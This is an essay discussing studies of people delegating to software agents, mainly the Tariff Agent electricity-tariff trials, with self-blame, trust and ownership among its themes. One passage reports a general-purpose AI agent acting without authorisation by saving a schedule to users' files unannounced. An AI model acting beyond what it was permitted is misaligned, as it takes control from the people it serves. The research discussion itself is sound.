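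Fell's study also gives a reason to be careful about the second guideline. Participants read a description of themselves that the language model had written, corrected it, and tested the agent on a few energy questions. If its answers were wrong, Fell updated the description and ran the test again. In the end, ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. But when Fell put new questions to the people and their agents separately, the answers matched closely for some pairs and hardly at all for others. Every agent that took the opposite side from its owner on a proposal to slow car charging when renewable power was scarce was in favour of it. Fell argues that helping to build the agents made people trust them too much, because they had seen the agents improve on the test questions but had not seen them fail on others.

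Tariff Agent's correction feature could have had a similar effect. The researchers hoped that users would gain confidence in the system when they saw the estimated costs change in response to their own figures, and they would have gained it whether or not the figures were right. But users also received a report the next day, showing any loss from being on the wrong tariff. Fell's participants never saw how their agents had done on the new questions.

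## The second tariff-switching trial: twelve households for six weeks

The first trial's two weeks were too short to tell whether people would give Tariff Agent more independence as they got used to it, or lose patience with its mistakes. Some participants thought they might try the fully autonomous setting or ask for fewer reports if they had longer. Alan and colleagues therefore ran a second trial, in which 12 new households used a revised version for 42 days. They tried to recruit a wider range of people this time. The participants included a priest, two retired people, a software consultant and an unemployed man with a child. Five of the 12 lived alone.

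### Eight tariffs and no wind

The researchers dropped wind power because some people in the first trial had stayed on a wind tariff for environmental reasons even when it was not the cheapest. *Managing Energy Tariffs with Agents* (Alan, Costanza and colleagues, 2015), their first report on the new trial, describes eight tariffs, each with its own standing charge and unit rate. Each was the cheapest for a particular range of daily use, so the household's own consumption was now the only thing to forecast.

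In an invented example, one tariff costs 20p a day plus 20p per kilowatt-hour, and another costs 60p a day plus 12p per kilowatt-hour. Both come to £1.20 if the household uses 5 kilowatt-hours in a day. Suppose the agent forecasts 4 and picks the first tariff, which should cost £1.00 rather than £1.08. If the household then uses 8, it pays £1.80, which is 24p more than the £1.56 it would have paid on the second tariff.

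A bad forecast is harmless if it falls on the same side of the 5 kilowatt-hour threshold as the household's actual use. If the agent forecasts 6 and the household uses 12, the second tariff is still the right one. Eight tariffs have seven such thresholds, which makes mistakes more likely, but wrongly picking the neighbouring tariff usually costs little.

The agent still used a simple forecast that copied the last complete day's use. Everyone again started on the suggestion-only setting, but users could now choose to get reports daily, every three or five days, or weekly. Each participant had a budget of £80. On average they spent about £37 of it, or 87p a day, and kept £43.

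### What the agent and its users got right

Four of the 12 households moved to the semi-autonomous setting and none chose the fully autonomous one. None asked for fewer reports either, although the researchers had added that option because earlier users thought they would want it. This group was no more willing to delegate after six weeks than the first group, half of whom had moved to a more autonomous setting within two weeks. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance.

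The interviews explain some of the reluctance better than the first trial's did. Dionisia, a chemistry student, liked to be in control of what she spent. Evelyn, who was retired, said she would "never use automatically select ever" because she might not agree with the choice. But she had little basis for choosing a tariff herself, because she found it impossible to predict her own use. She would plan to run the washing machine or the cooker and then not do it.

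The agent predicted the best tariff 65 per cent of the time, and households were on the best tariff 61 per cent of the time, a difference of less than two days over the six weeks. Comparing these figures is a poor test of people against software, because users' corrections fed into the agent's predictions and the agent made some of the switches itself. Alan and colleagues do not report how much the wrong tariffs cost.

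The agent texted 139 suggestions and users accepted 38 per cent of them, compared with 66 per cent in the first trial. The 38 per cent figure understates how often users agreed with the agent. They also switched tariff by hand 59 times, and 49 of those times they chose the tariff it recommended, early enough in the day that it never texted them. If these 49 count as accepted suggestions, users followed about 102 out of 188, or 54 per cent.

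All but one participant corrected the forecast of their own use at least once. Of the 110 corrections, 85 (77 per cent) led to the right tariff. If each correction was for a different day, households were on the right tariff for about 56 per cent of the remaining days. This difference may not mean that human input made the agent much better.

People chose when to step in, so the totals don't show how much their corrections helped. Someone going away for the weekend can be almost certain of using very little electricity, but the agent might have picked the right tariff anyway. On a laundry day, the correction may have prevented a mistake. To measure the benefit, the researchers needed to work out which tariff the agent would have picked on the same 110 days without help. They had the meter readings to do this, but they report only the totals.

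Visits to the website fell sharply after the first week and then levelled off. Over the whole trial, each person opened about 1.2 pages a day, compared with 3.5 in the shorter first trial. Even so, participants opened the site or answered a suggestion at least once every two and a half days on average. Alan and colleagues see this as a sign that flexible autonomy keeps people involved. They contrast it with research on the Nest thermostat, which found that owners interacted with it less over time and missed chances to save energy. Daily texts and a cash-like reward probably helped too, and the trial had no comparison group without the adjustable settings.

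Part of the system's appeal had little to do with tariffs. Lucy, an estate manager, stopped leaving the television on for her dog once she saw how much electricity she was using, and reported that "he sits in silence now". Peter also described the system mainly as a way to monitor his use. Any money they saved this way came from using less electricity, which a simple energy display might also have helped them do.

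### Living with the mistakes

These participants were more aware of the agent's failings than the first group, probably because they had lived with it for longer. Stewart, the software consultant, estimated that it succeeded every other day. He had checked the site daily at first, then became "a bit more lazy" and let the agent do the switching. He thought he would make the same mistakes himself, and that logging in every day to correct it was more effort than it was worth. His tolerance was sensible, because he had a rough idea of how often the agent failed and how little it mattered.

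Arthur, the other retired participant, was also relaxed about errors, as long as he got a message straight away saying that yesterday's suggestion had been wrong. The reports gave the previous day's saving or loss, but three users found those figures confusing because they could not tell what the agent was comparing their spending with.

Gonca, a master's student, sometimes noticed a tariff change after the 9pm deadline for altering it, and then put off her laundry to suit the tariff the agent had picked. Like some users of Agent B, she was fitting her housework around the software, which was supposed to choose a tariff to suit the housework. Alan remarks that telling Tariff Agent about a planned wash was almost like booking it.

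### Who took the blame

When the researchers asked about wrong tariffs, participants mostly held themselves responsible. Lucy said, "It is my mistake because I have not informed the system" about something she knew would change her energy use. Chloe, a community manager, thought the system "sort of gives responsibility back to the energy user". Gerard, who worked in media production, said, "I think it was always my fault". He had become annoyed with himself and started to trust the machine more than his own judgement.

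Alan and colleagues attribute this to flexible autonomy. Users knew they could change the setting, correct the forecast and check the results, so they felt in control and therefore responsible. Alan and colleagues contrast their finding with *The Buck Stops There* (Stout, Dennis and Wells, 2014), which suggested that people delegate to software partly to shift blame onto it.

The two studies conflict less than this implies. Stout and colleagues asked 94 business students to imagine an agent called TARA that could book their travel to job interviews. In some versions TARA needed approval before booking, and in others it booked without it. The researchers also varied how closely the university and the recruiting companies would examine the arrangements. As the researchers expected, students were more willing to delegate if they could approve the booking. They also expected students who felt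 more accountable to be less willing to delegate, but found the opposite.

They explained this surprise as blame-shifting, but they did not measure blame, no booking went wrong, and they called for more research to test the idea. Someone could hand over a task hoping for an excuse and still feel guilty when it goes badly. The students also expected to justify themselves to an employer, whereas a Tariff Agent user who lost 20p had nobody to answer to, except perhaps a researcher.

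*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) gives some support to Alan and colleagues' view that explicit permission matters. It reports on students who tried a general-purpose AI agent on tasks such as email and planning. They generally rated its work as successful, but some were uncomfortable that it had acted without authorisation, for instance by saving a schedule to their files without telling them. In the tariff trial, by contrast, the agent produced wrong results but users complained little. They had decided for themselves how much the agent could do, and it told them whenever it switched tariffs.

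However, the trial cannot show that the adjustable settings caused the self-blame, because every participant had them. Lucy's comment is about the forecast, and she blamed herself for not telling the agent something. An agent with one fixed setting and a box for corrections might have produced the same reaction.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people may take the blame even without any such settings. In four experiments, 1,801 people read about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful lending mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. In three of the experiments, some or all participants imagined being on the team. Those who did took more responsibility if their teammate was an AI than if it was a human, by 7 to 10 points on a 100-point scale, although the story gave no sign that they had done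 anything wrong. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people saw the AI as having less autonomy, which left the human as the one who could have acted differently. The participants had not delegated anything or lost any money, so the experiments are only a rough parallel to six weeks with Tariff Agent.

Several features of the tariff trial would have encouraged participants to blame themselves anyway. Costs averaged 87p a day, so most mistakes must have cost only pence and been easy to forgive. The agent also came from a university, which Alan and colleagues think may explain why people who worried about who would run such a system did not blame it. The interviewers belonged to the team that had built the agent, so criticising it meant criticising them. Peter even told his interviewer that he preferred making the choice himself to "letting you to decide".

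### Credit for learning it never did

Another reason is that several participants overestimated the agent's abilities. Arthur believed it built up a pattern of his use over days or weeks. Lucy guessed it looked at the same day in earlier weeks and became more accurate as it collected data. Gerard wondered "how smart it was". The agent never learned anything, and participants could read on the home page how it made its forecast.

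Alan and colleagues suggest that people may have become used to software that learns, or may have expected the agent to learn as a person would, and that the word "agent" may have encouraged this expectation. The researchers had chosen a simple rule partly so that users would understand it, but these users did not.

The misunderstanding can lead users to blame themselves for the agent's mistakes. Suppose Lucy does a lot of washing on a Saturday and forgets to tell the agent. Its forecast for Saturday is too low because it copies Thursday's use, and she could reasonably take some responsibility for that. But the agent then copies Saturday's use into its forecast for Monday, which is too high. Although this second mistake comes entirely from the rule, a user who believes the agent has learned the household's habits is likely to blame both mistakes on their own unpredictability.

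### Whether self-blame is good for users

Alan and colleagues regard the self-blame as promising. They hope that people who share responsibility with an agent will work with it for longer, rather than blame it for everything and give up. This is reasonable for mistakes like Lucy's, because she knew something the agent couldn't find out and could tell it next time.

Gerard's reaction is more worrying. He concluded that "the machine knows what it is doing, just leave it alone", although the agent's predictions were wrong about a third of the time. Flexible autonomy relies on users to notice when to intervene. If the agent's mistakes make users doubt themselves, they may stop checking it when it needs closer supervision.

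Users' self-blame could also benefit a company that runs a bad agent. The researchers knew their forecast would make mistakes, and participants apologised for those mistakes. A company with equally forgiving customers would have little reason to improve its forecasts. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the excessive responsibility that falls on the human operator nearest to an automated system. Participants in the tariff trial took on this responsibility without anyone accusing them.

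Arthur's request suggests a partial remedy. The daily report could have shown whether a wrong tariff resulted from a user's mistaken correction or from the agent's forecast alone. The agent already had the information needed to do this.

### Handing over the vegetables

Fischer and several of the same colleagues later studied delegation in a service that people already paid for. *Learning from the Veg Box* (Verame, Costanza and colleagues, 2018) followed 11 households that received boxes of fruit and vegetables, nearly all from a community farm in Sutton, London. Customers chose the size of their box, but the farm chose most of its contents. Five households already subscribed to a scheme, and the researchers gave the other six two weeks of free boxes. For 14 days, participants sent photographs and notes about what they cooked or threw away, and the researchers interviewed them before and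 after. According to Verame's thesis, *Helping Users Adopt and Delegate Agency to Autonomous Agents in Everyday Life* (2018), Fischer's part was to give feedback throughout the project.

People let the farm choose because they wanted to support local growers, eat with the seasons or have a healthier diet, and many enjoyed the surprise. Daphne thought the boxes got her out of a cooking rut. The authors suggest that people may tolerate unpredictability if they understand and accept its cause, which here was the season. Some participants planned their other shopping around the farm's list, and Emily hid the vegetables she disliked in soup.

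They lost patience when the box no longer served the purpose they had chosen it for. Andrea saw little point in a local scheme that supplied bananas from Peru. Tanya compared the prices with her supermarket's and cancelled when the farm introduced a small collection fee. Others had trouble with waste, or with boxes that arrived after they had done the week's shopping.

The authors acknowledge that these households were delegating to people, not software, but the comparison still suggests that tolerance depends on what the user hopes to gain. A strange vegetable might lead to a good dinner, whereas Tariff Agent's users had mainly the money and the saved effort to weigh against its mistakes.

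Sofia, a designer, also blamed herself, saying that some vegetables probably went in the bin "just because we are ignorant, or lazy to Google it". She had not picked those vegetables, and the box had no autonomy settings. People may simply tend to blame themselves for what goes wrong at home. Alan and colleagues allow for something similar when they suggest that people see their energy use as a very personal matter, about which an automatic system can have only limited information.

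### Who should run the agent

Near the end of the tariff interviews, the researchers asked who would own the system if it were real. Many participants wanted the government or an independent organisation to provide it, and nobody said it didn't matter. Evelyn's ideal was "somebody who has got no vested interest in what tariff it is". Gerard also preferred the government, but couldn't realistically imagine anyone except the power companies doing it. Everyone in the first trial had said they distrusted energy companies, and the 2013 focus groups had raised the same worry about ownership.

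Two of the people who used the semi-autonomous setting already received emails about cheaper tariffs. Gerard got one whenever switching would save him more than £50 a year. Services that did the switching themselves appeared in Britain over the next few years, and Evelyn's question applied to them in practice. Flipper charged customers an annual fee. Look After My Bills was free but took commission from the suppliers it moved people to, so it had an interest in which tariff they ended up on.

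A fee avoids that conflict, but it has to come out of the customer's savings. Both kinds of service also depended on cheaper tariffs being available. When wholesale gas prices soared in late 2021, the deals below the regulator's price cap largely disappeared. For a time, most households were best off staying on their existing tariff, so a switching agent could earn no commission from them and would have found it hard to charge them a fee.
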